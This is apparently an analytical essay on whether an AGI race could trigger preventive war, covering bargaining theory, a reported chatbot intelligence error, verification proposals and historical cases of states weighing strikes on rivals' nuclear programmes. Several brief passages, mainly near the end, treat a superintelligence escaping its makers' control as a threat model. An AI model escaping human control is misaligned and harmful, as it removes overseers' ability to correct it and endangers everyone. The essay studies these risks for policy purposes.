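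To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could meanwhile build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or even hide small nuclear devices inside the attacker's territory. If Fearon is right, the weaker state's chance of protecting its most vital interests would not fall sharply when the other state builds AGI, and most of the reason for a preventive war disappears.

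Fearon means this to apply to superintelligence as well as AGI, but the argument is weaker there. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and he doubts anyone can usefully define a capability that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's case is most convincing for systems whose limits engineers can still discuss, such as better sensors or missile defences. Leaders may also act on a fear that Fearon considers unfounded. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever it can really do.

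A high *c* therefore makes war much less likely without ruling it out. In the example, the declining state's worst outcome under peace was to get nothing in the future. Suppose its leaders expect something worse, such as the destruction of their state, and count that future as −2 whether they reach it by losing a war or by falling behind in peace. Fighting now is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) − *c*, or 1.6 − *c*. Peace is worth at most 1 − 2, or −1, once *c* is at least 0.5. Fighting is better than peace when *c* is below 2.6, so a *c* of 2 is no longer enough to prevent war.

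A government may also choose an attack that only risks nuclear war. If a strike on data centres had a one in ten chance of starting a war with a loss of 10, the expected loss would be 1, below the original threshold of 1.4. But the 0.6 would then have to be the probability that the strike secured the future for the attacker, which is high for a single strike.

### The case that war is coming

In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects a war later this century that kills billions, fought over whether to build "artilects", his name for artificial intellects far beyond our own. He expects people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who think the danger to humanity is too great. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, and the Cosmists would prepare for the attack.

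De Garis's reasoning resembles Fearon's account of preventive war, but he doesn't explain, as Fearon does, why the two sides could not compromise. The sides he describes are also movements rather than states. He was right that people would disagree bitterly about building superhuman AI, but so far they have mostly fought over it through ordinary politics. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, mentions a researcher's public resignation and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Pause AI, a campaign group, has demonstrated outside Downing Street.

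Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars are usually started by a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. If there are several great powers, the declining one has to be much stronger than each of the others before it dares to attack, but if there are only two, rough equality may be enough. A state fears decline most when it leads in military strength but trails in the economic and human resources on which future strength depends. Such a state may also choose a dangerous confrontation short of war to try to stop its decline.

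In Copeland's theory, the risk of a war over AI depends on which country is ahead. If the United States keeps its lead, China is the declining state, but it has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and less reason to expect a major war to go well. If China is about to overtake the United States, the United States becomes a dominant military power that fears decline, which is the more dangerous case under the theory.

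In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason to expect an attack. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, the loser has as strong a motive to stop the winner as the winner has to race. They advise the United States to seek cooperation, because under these assumptions a race defeats its own purpose. They do not conclude that war is inevitable.

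*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains why promises would be especially weak in this case. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies. But according to the paper, a country that alone develops superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could then punish it for anything. Other countries might gladly share in the wealth that superintelligence would create, but they couldn't be sure that the winner would share it.

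There is some historical support for this. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, and thinks fear of a rival's growth usually makes leaders more willing to run risks but tends to produce war only together with other causes, such as bluffing and miscalculation. He thinks this was true even of Germany in 1914. On this view, a commitment problem over AI would make every other dispute between the powers more dangerous, most obviously the one over Taiwan.

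### Reasons to doubt it

Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides and conclude that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict. Their reasons for doubt include that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it does not exist yet, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, among others.

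On the other side, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take a similar risk rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop of self-improvement.

Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Attacking a nuclear power will remain difficult, but disbelief in superintelligence helps keep the peace only while AI is unimpressive, and it may fade quickly. A government that ignored superintelligence for years could become convinced within months that a rival was about to build it, and would then have very little time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues point out that this disbelief also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

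It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American and US-associated actors have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in one either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected AI to decide which country ruled the other would be unlikely to do that. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe the American story.

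The worked example helps explain why published estimates of the chance of a preventive attack differ so much. One analyst may think that AI will cut the weaker side's chance of winning to 0.1 and another that nuclear weapons will keep it near 0.6, and no past event shows which is right. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) suggests a more basic limit on prediction. Leaders take account of whatever they can observe in advance when they bargain, so what tips them into war tends to be something they could not observe. Gartzke argues that explaining why a particular war broke out therefore amounts to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. An analyst can say which conditions make war over AI more likely, but this theory does not support saying that a particular war is certain.

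### War by accident

A war could also begin without any government deciding that it needed one, which is a separate danger from preventive war. A recent incident shows how AI might contribute to this danger, although the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested.

In The Intercept on 28 September 2026, Biddle claimed that AI had almost started a war between the United States and China. He was commenting on an earlier CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to CNN, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

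Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

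There is decent evidence that the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, though CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo was. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that had supplied the underlying information did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that this almost started a war rests on one source's judgement. China might have answered a boarding with force, or it might have protested and demanded compensation. Biddle writes that the incident could even have led to human extinction, but that would have required a series of later decisions to go wrong.

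The incident matters because a polished report made a guess look like established intelligence in the middle of a war, though it had nothing to do with a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen in a nuclear crisis, when officials may have only minutes to judge large amounts of AI-generated data. They also fear that an adversary could manipulate the AI systems, and that a weaker nuclear state might automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed, is a precedent. Several states have promised that humans will remain in charge, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power will keep to this. They accept that AI might sometimes make decisions more rational.

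A crisis becomes more dangerous if striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Let *f* be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if the other side does. If everything at stake in the dispute is worth 1, and the war costs the two states *a* and *b*, then no peaceful division is stable when

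*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*.

If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent, peace fails when the two sides' combined losses from war would be less than 40 per cent of the value of what they are fighting over. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater, so this extreme case is unlikely between nuclear powers. Fearon doubts that it has ever caused a war by itself. But a smaller first-strike advantage still leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep, and false beliefs about AI could lead states to see an advantage where none exists. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in the middle of a crisis.

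Small yearly risks of accidental war add up. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in twenty years would be about 18 per cent. Rendall and colleagues consider it close to certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. In that sense a war can be unavoidable even if nobody can predict when it will come. But this assumes that the yearly risk never falls close to zero, and governments can change that risk. Halving it to 0.5 per cent would cut the twenty-year risk to under 10 per cent.

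### What would remove the problem

A rising state can avoid a preventive attack by limiting its own growth, which Fearon notes may be in its interest. In the worked example, if the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a future war would be worth 1.5 − *c* to it, and peace could offer up to 2.5 − *c*, more than the 2.4 − *c* from fighting now. Any later chance above about 0.47 would be enough for peace to offer more than fighting now. The two states can therefore let the balance of power shift, as long as it does not shift too far too quickly.

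The limits would have to be verifiable, because secret work on a breakthrough would bring back the sudden shift they were meant to prevent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell whether a data centre's work is authorised from what they can see of it. He favours audits and penalties that escalate from losing access to new chips, to tariffs and trade embargoes, to the threat of military action. States would know the rules in advance, which he thinks makes such a threat different from a preemptive strike.

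Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, are more pessimistic about inspection, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This could help officials interpret a rival's deployments in a crisis. It would help less with the commitment problem, because a superintelligence a company built for civilian purposes would still shift the balance of power.

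Limits on computing hardware may also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available machines. They think safety research is easier to share, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make loss of control less likely, but a country that did so could still race for dominance.

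A state can also protect itself without an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities. The aim is for the country to survive the arrival of AGI whoever builds it first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In the worked example, resilience raises the declining state's later chance of winning, so the rival must go on offering it reasonable terms. This has an advantage over a treaty because the declining state can do it alone and does not have to trust anyone.

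Resilience has drawbacks too. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if maintaining the forces that deter an attack indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Protecting AI projects would also undermine MAIM by making them harder to sabotage. Because Frelinger and Mueller would not restrict the pace of AI, their plan leaves the risk of losing control largely unchanged.

A more speculative solution is to make promises more reliable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways AI might do this. Better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, and developers could train a superintelligence to refuse to help its own country dominate others. But leaders can sincerely promise restraint and then change their minds once they have the power to do as they like. A system that refuses to help with conquest would remove that power, though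 a rival would need to check that it had been trained to refuse and that nobody could retrain it.

The United States and China announced an AI channel in September 2026. Such a channel could be most useful for preventing accidents. If American officials had been about to board the Chinese ship, a quick exchange with Beijing might have exposed the chatbot's mistake, provided each side believed the other. Talking cannot by itself solve a commitment problem, but any verified limits would have to start with it. By early October the channel was too new to show whether either government would rely on it in a crisis.

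More openness is not always safer, though. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that faster and more transparent development could make relations steadier. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. In Powell's account of the 1930s, as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims, it became more certain that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. Transparency about AI would likewise alarm a government that had underestimated its rival, though it would calm one that had overestimated it.

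### Whether "it will come anyway" is a reason to fight now

None of this shows that a war over AI is unavoidable. Even a government that thinks one is likely still has to ask whether fighting later would be worse than fighting now, and by how much.

Suppose a war now would do 1 unit of harm. If the government sees a 40 per cent chance of war later and expects that war to be one and a half times as bad, the expected harm of waiting is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 units, so waiting is better. At that probability, the later war would have to be more than two and a half times as bad to justify fighting now on these grounds. Even a war that is certain to happen is worth postponing if it would be no worse later, because people get to live through the years in between. The United States and China can already do each other terrible damage, so a later war is less likely to be several times worse.

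The argument also applies only to a state that expects to grow weaker. A state that is pulling ahead does better to wait, even if it is sure that war will come. An American who believes that the United States is winning the AI race therefore cannot use the argument to recommend an American attack, and the same belief implies that China has a reason to attack. If both governments believe that they are falling behind, both may want to fight immediately, although at least one of them is probably wrong.

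It gives a little more support to someone whose main concern is loss of control. In the first section's inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *W*, *W* was the full harm of a war compared with a peace in which no war happens. If a later war is likely anyway, fighting now adds only the difference between the harm of a war now and the expected harm of the later one. With the numbers above, that difference is 1 − 0.6, or 40 per cent of a war's full harm. This makes the inequality easier to satisfy. But it assumes that fighting now would prevent the later war instead of helping to bring it about, and it doesn't show that *q* is lower than *p*, which means that the war would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

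## Great powers that weighed war to stop a rival's growing strength

Governments have often had to choose between fighting a rising rival now and waiting, sometimes partly because of the rival's new weapons. But no great power seems to have gone to war with another mainly over a new technology. The closest cases are two wars in which fear of decline played a part, and several episodes in which leaders considered destroying a rival's new weapons but did not.

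### The naval race before 1914

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain, which imported much of its food by sea. Admiral John Fisher became the Royal Navy's senior officer in October 1904. Late that year he suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning attack it in port without declaring war, as Britain had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king told him he must be mad. Fisher raised the idea again in 1908, but the government never took it up.

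Germans worried about such an attack all the same. In early 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the port of Kiel, and some parents kept their children home from school. The historian Jonathan Steinberg called this fear the "Copenhagen complex".

Britain outbuilt Germany instead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than earlier ones that it made them all obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms, but Britain stayed ahead, and by 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army again. The naval race helped turn Britain against Germany, though few historians think it started the war in 1914.

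The German battle fleet never took control of the sea. German submarines came closer to defeating Britain, by sinking merchant ships in 1917, but the German navy had no submarines in service in 1904. If Fisher had got his way, Britain would have started a war to destroy ships that were less dangerous than they looked, and Germany would still have been free to develop the submarines that mattered more.

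### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Germany's generals feared Russia more than the Royal Navy. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways towards the German border, and it expected to finish by about 1917. The railways threatened Germany's plan to defeat France before the slow Russian army could assemble. According to the foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win.

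Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made the decision. In July 1914 they promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and on 1 August Germany declared war on Russia. Historians still disagree about why. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to make their country a world power, while Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility across several governments. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railway timetables on which mobilisation depended, and David Stevenson emphasises the arms race on land. Even for Taylor and Stevenson, railways mattered because they made the balance of power shift faster, which made waiting look more dangerous.

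Russia was growing stronger, so Moltke's fear had some basis. But the war brought down Germany's monarchy and killed about two million of its soldiers, and Russia collapsed into revolution in 1917, the year Moltke had expected it to be ready.

In 1941 Japan's leaders expected their position against the United States to worsen if they waited. Their navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, and they expected American shipbuilding to reduce that to about 30 per cent by 1944. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that summer, the United States also cut off most of Japan's oil. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who might die in an operation but would certainly get worse without one. The cabinet of Tojo Hideki and the military chiefs agreed on war at conferences with the emperor in November and December.

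The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks Japan's leaders understood how poor their chances in a war were but preferred it to a decline that looked certain. The historian Michael Barnhart stresses an older ambition to make Japan economically self-sufficient, which had helped lead it into China. Technology is a secondary factor in both accounts. Japan was right that the embargo would cripple its fleet, but its own conquests had provoked the embargo. The war killed about three million Japanese and ended in occupation. Both governments suffered an outcome worse than the decline they had feared.

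### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Some people thought the United States should use that time to force a settlement. The most famous was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who expected a later war, with atomic bombs on both sides, to cause terrible destruction. He wanted the West to use the threat of war against the Soviet Union to secure a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy.

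Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examines more than a dozen public statements that Russell made between 1945 and 1948, and separates three positions that critics have run together:

- The West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- The West should attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls, and it will probably accept them.
- The West should attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls, and it will probably refuse.

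Perkins thinks it matters morally whether someone expects the Soviet Union to accept, because a person who does is not recommending a policy that he believes will directly cause a war.

From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly argued for giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum. In a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. If it did not, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin, because only one side would have atomic bombs. In 1945 he had set out conditions for such a war. The opposing state must have refused to join the world government and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the victors must be able to win without exhausting themselves, the world government must be democratic, and the aim must be a system that makes wars less likely. In a private letter in September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia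 within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

His confidence faded in 1948, after communists staged a coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In March he still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he repeated the recommendation in a letter to Walter Marseille and added that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

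That November Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, there were three alternatives: war before Russia had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He said he could not accept submission and that the choice between the two wars seemed clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Perkins points out that he was answering a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war, and that in his talk he had urged the West to strengthen its defences. This reading is generous, because Russell's reasoning left early war as the only acceptable choice. He had omitted a fourth alternative, peaceful coexistence, though he had sketched a version of it in 1945, when he suggested that an American-led alliance could make war less likely without a world government.

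In 1953 Russell said that communists had invented the claim that he had supported preventive atomic war against Russia. The next year Marseille published the letter Russell had written to him in 1948. In 1959 Russell told the BBC that the charge was "entirely true" and that he had forgotten. Perkins doubts this explanation, because the 1953 denial referred readers to a 1951 letter in which Russell had admitted hoping that threats would work. Perkins suggests that Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille, and then played it down by confessing to the milder position of his earlier speeches. That is a guess about Russell's motives, but it would explain why he described himself in his autobiography as confident in 1948 that the Soviets would agree, when he had written the opposite in the letter.

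Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell's position was not preventive war, because he intended the threat of war to prevent war. Perkins replied that he didn't mind what people called the policy as long as they understood it. Russell himself acknowledged to the BBC that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. The distinction between threatening war and advocating it did little for his reputation. Bone reports that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 that his recent statements on preventive war were incompatible with being its president.

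### The debate in Washington

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and design the atomic bomb, is often quoted as a bolder advocate of war. In his best-known remark, which *Life* magazine reported in 1957, shortly after his death, he said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, why not one o'clock. He did not make this argument in any published paper, but in 1951 he wrote to a colleague that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war. If that was true, there was a case for fighting before the Soviet Union could do more damage in return. But he could not know that the war would come, and so far it hasn't. By 1955, in his essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he recommended patience and flexibility.

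Similar ideas circulated in the armed forces. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the notion of preventive war became widespread in postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first.

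In the summer of 1950, two American officials spoke more openly about starting a war. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned him. A few days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

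By then there was already a strong military objection. The historian David Holloway relates that a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied the likely effects of atomic bombing and concluded in May 1949 that destroying seventy cities would not be enough to beat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into their war plan.

NSC-68, a secret US policy paper that called for a large military build-up, rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950. According to the *NSC-68* chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, he thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. But his team expected that after an atomic attack the Soviet government would refuse to surrender and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that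 many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideologies. They did accept preemption, and wanted the United States to strike before a Soviet attack landed if it could.

President Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than his public statements suggest. In September 1953, weeks after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his Secretary of State that an endless arms race might force the United States to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this contradicted every principle on which the country was founded.

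Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In the summer of 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war, and around the end of the year he approved a policy that formally rejected it.

Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) showed how common thoughts of preventive war had been in the United States. The asset was the American lead in nuclear weapons, which was shrinking as the Soviet Union caught up. Trachtenberg argues that this worry affected policy even though nobody launched a preventive war. American officials avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951, when they thought the country was weak, and were more willing to take risks once a military build-up had made it stronger.

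The fear behind the debate was partly right. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of his first atomic test, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder. By the 1960s the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, but it never used a nuclear weapon in war.

### China's bomb, 1960–64

President John F. Kennedy had similar fears about China, and his officials studied an attack in much more detail. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. In January 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would upset world politics intolerably. The administration also feared that other Asian countries would build nuclear weapons in response.

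In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China into signing a test ban, ranging from sabotage and blockade to air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They warned in a covering memo that overt force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved, because China might retaliate and the conflict might escalate. Kennedy therefore sent Averell Harriman to Moscow in July with instructions to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

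Kennedy then considered the government on Taiwan as a partner. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men far inland without being shot down, and said he didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba.

In October 1963, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, completed the first careful study of how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of power. American forces could reach China, but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so he expected Chinese leaders to use nuclear weapons first only if they were under serious attack.

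In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on a possible attack. He concluded that completely destroying the targets would take too many American bomber flights, and that a team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. The United States also might not have found all the important sites. Johnson thought a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

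Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, agreed with his advisers on 15 September 1964 that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. They kept open the possibility of an attack if war broke out for other reasons. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again, without success. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Kennedy's fears about Chinese behaviour did not come true. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and within eight years an American president was visiting Beijing. The fear that more countries would get the bomb was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but the United States could have gained something from it. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued in 1964 that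 Robert Johnson had underrated both the damage that two or three Chinese bombs could do to American cities and the value of discouraging other countries from building their own.

### Soviet threats in 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union was asking about an attack on China. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought several more battles over the following months. Chen and Wilson judge in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos* that the clashes brought the two countries to the brink of general war.

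On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The documents in Burr (2001), *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, show that the Americans were unsure how to interpret the question. The State Department called it a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, disagreed because he thought the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. One of his staff wrote that a limited war might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing the American reaction to a real plan, trying to frighten China, or both.

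Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, concludes that the Soviet threats partly worked. China ignored them until late August, when the head of the CIA told the press that the Soviets had been sounding out foreign governments. It then agreed to negotiate over the border, but it kept its nuclear weapons. Its leaders became so frightened that they suspected the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In mid-October they left Beijing, and on 18 October they put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time they have done so. The Soviet government had almost certainly not wanted to frighten them that much.

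Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little influence on China's decision to carry out the ambush, although the attack might suggest that the bomb had made China aggressive. He finds that Mao wanted to deter a Soviet attack by showing that China would fight. Lüthi warns against reading too much planning into these events, because China, the Soviet Union and the United States all lacked a settled policy towards one another that year.

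### Whether restraint was the safer bet

American leaders considered war to stop a rival's nuclear weapons in the 1950s and again in the 1960s, and Soviet leaders may have done so in 1969. They held back each time, and no nuclear war followed. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that the fear of nuclear weapons has been out of proportion to the threat.

But two incidents also brought the world close to nuclear war, though historians dispute how close. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American warships harassed a Soviet submarine whose captain may have been about to fire a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report them as a real attack.

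Decades without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would still have been about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 93 per cent. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin (2019) argues more generally that although policymakers want lessons from nuclear history, good historians stress uncertainty and context and are wary of generalising.

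The early advocates of war had a better argument than the peaceful outcome suggests. Suppose that a war in 1949 would have killed 20 million people and a full nuclear war a few decades later would have killed 500 million. The early war would have saved lives on average if it reduced the chance of the later one by more than 4 percentage points. The fact that the later war never happened does not show that its chance was below 4 percent.

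A stronger objection relies only on what officials knew at the time and doesn't assume that the rival had good intentions. The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to survive the bombing of seventy cities, so the bombing might not have prevented a later war and would have given the Soviet Union more reason to start one. Robert Johnson similarly thought China would rebuild after an attack.

### How AI differs from the bomb

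The Chinese bomb could hurt Americans only if people fired it or had an accident with it, and the United States could deter those people from firing it. Other countries could also deter a government that used AI to seek dominance, as long as they could still retaliate. But a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control might not care about threats to their cities, so the experience of living with other countries' bombs is little guide to living with such a system. Someone who fears loss of control therefore has better reason to act early than Kennedy did.

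It should be easier to persuade a rival to stop building superintelligence than it would have been to persuade Mao to give up the bomb. Mao thought a bomb would protect China, and no American could convince him that it endangered China. A superintelligence beyond human control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so a government that understood the danger would have a selfish reason to stop. But the government would first have to believe in the danger, and even then it might accept the risk if it feared that a rival would build one first.

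Nuclear tests are also easy to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days. When China tested a bomb in 1964, its electromagnetic pulse was detected by eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect such a pulse, and analysis of the debris soon showed that the bomb contained uranium. Everyone could agree that China had the bomb. AI development has no equivalent signal, which is one reason critics doubt that MAIM would work.

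This difference is smaller for a government planning a preventive attack, because it has to act before the test. American intelligence on the Chinese programme was poor at that stage. Analysts assumed China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, although it had been producing highly enriched uranium since January 1964. In August they predicted China would not test before the end of the year, but the test came seven weeks later. Attackers who relied on these estimates could have hit the wrong plant first or attacked too late.

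President Johnson could postpone the question of using force against China's nuclear program because he did not expect a single test to make China dominant. After the test, the United States could still reassure its allies, warn Beijing and rely on its own much larger arsenal. If a superintelligence could disarm its maker's rivals or escape human control soon after it first ran, there might be no later chance to deter anyone. American advocates of preventive war made a similar claim about the Soviet bomb. They were right that the United States would lose the chance to attack at little risk to itself, but wrong if they thought catastrophe had to follow. With superintelligence, catastrophe could come much sooner after that chance was lost, and no case so far shows how soon.

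## Strikes on nuclear programmes and what they achieved

Great powers have so far refrained from attacking each other's weapons programmes, but governments have been more willing to attack those of weaker countries. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. These attacks are the closest precedents for a kinetic strike on a data centre.

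A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or highly enriched uranium. Uranium is usually enriched in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas at high speed to concentrate the part that splits most easily. Attackers have therefore targeted reactors, enrichment plants and the materials these depend on.

### Heavy water in Norway, 1942–44

During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow down the neutrons in a reactor. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, and the Allies tried to cut off the supply.

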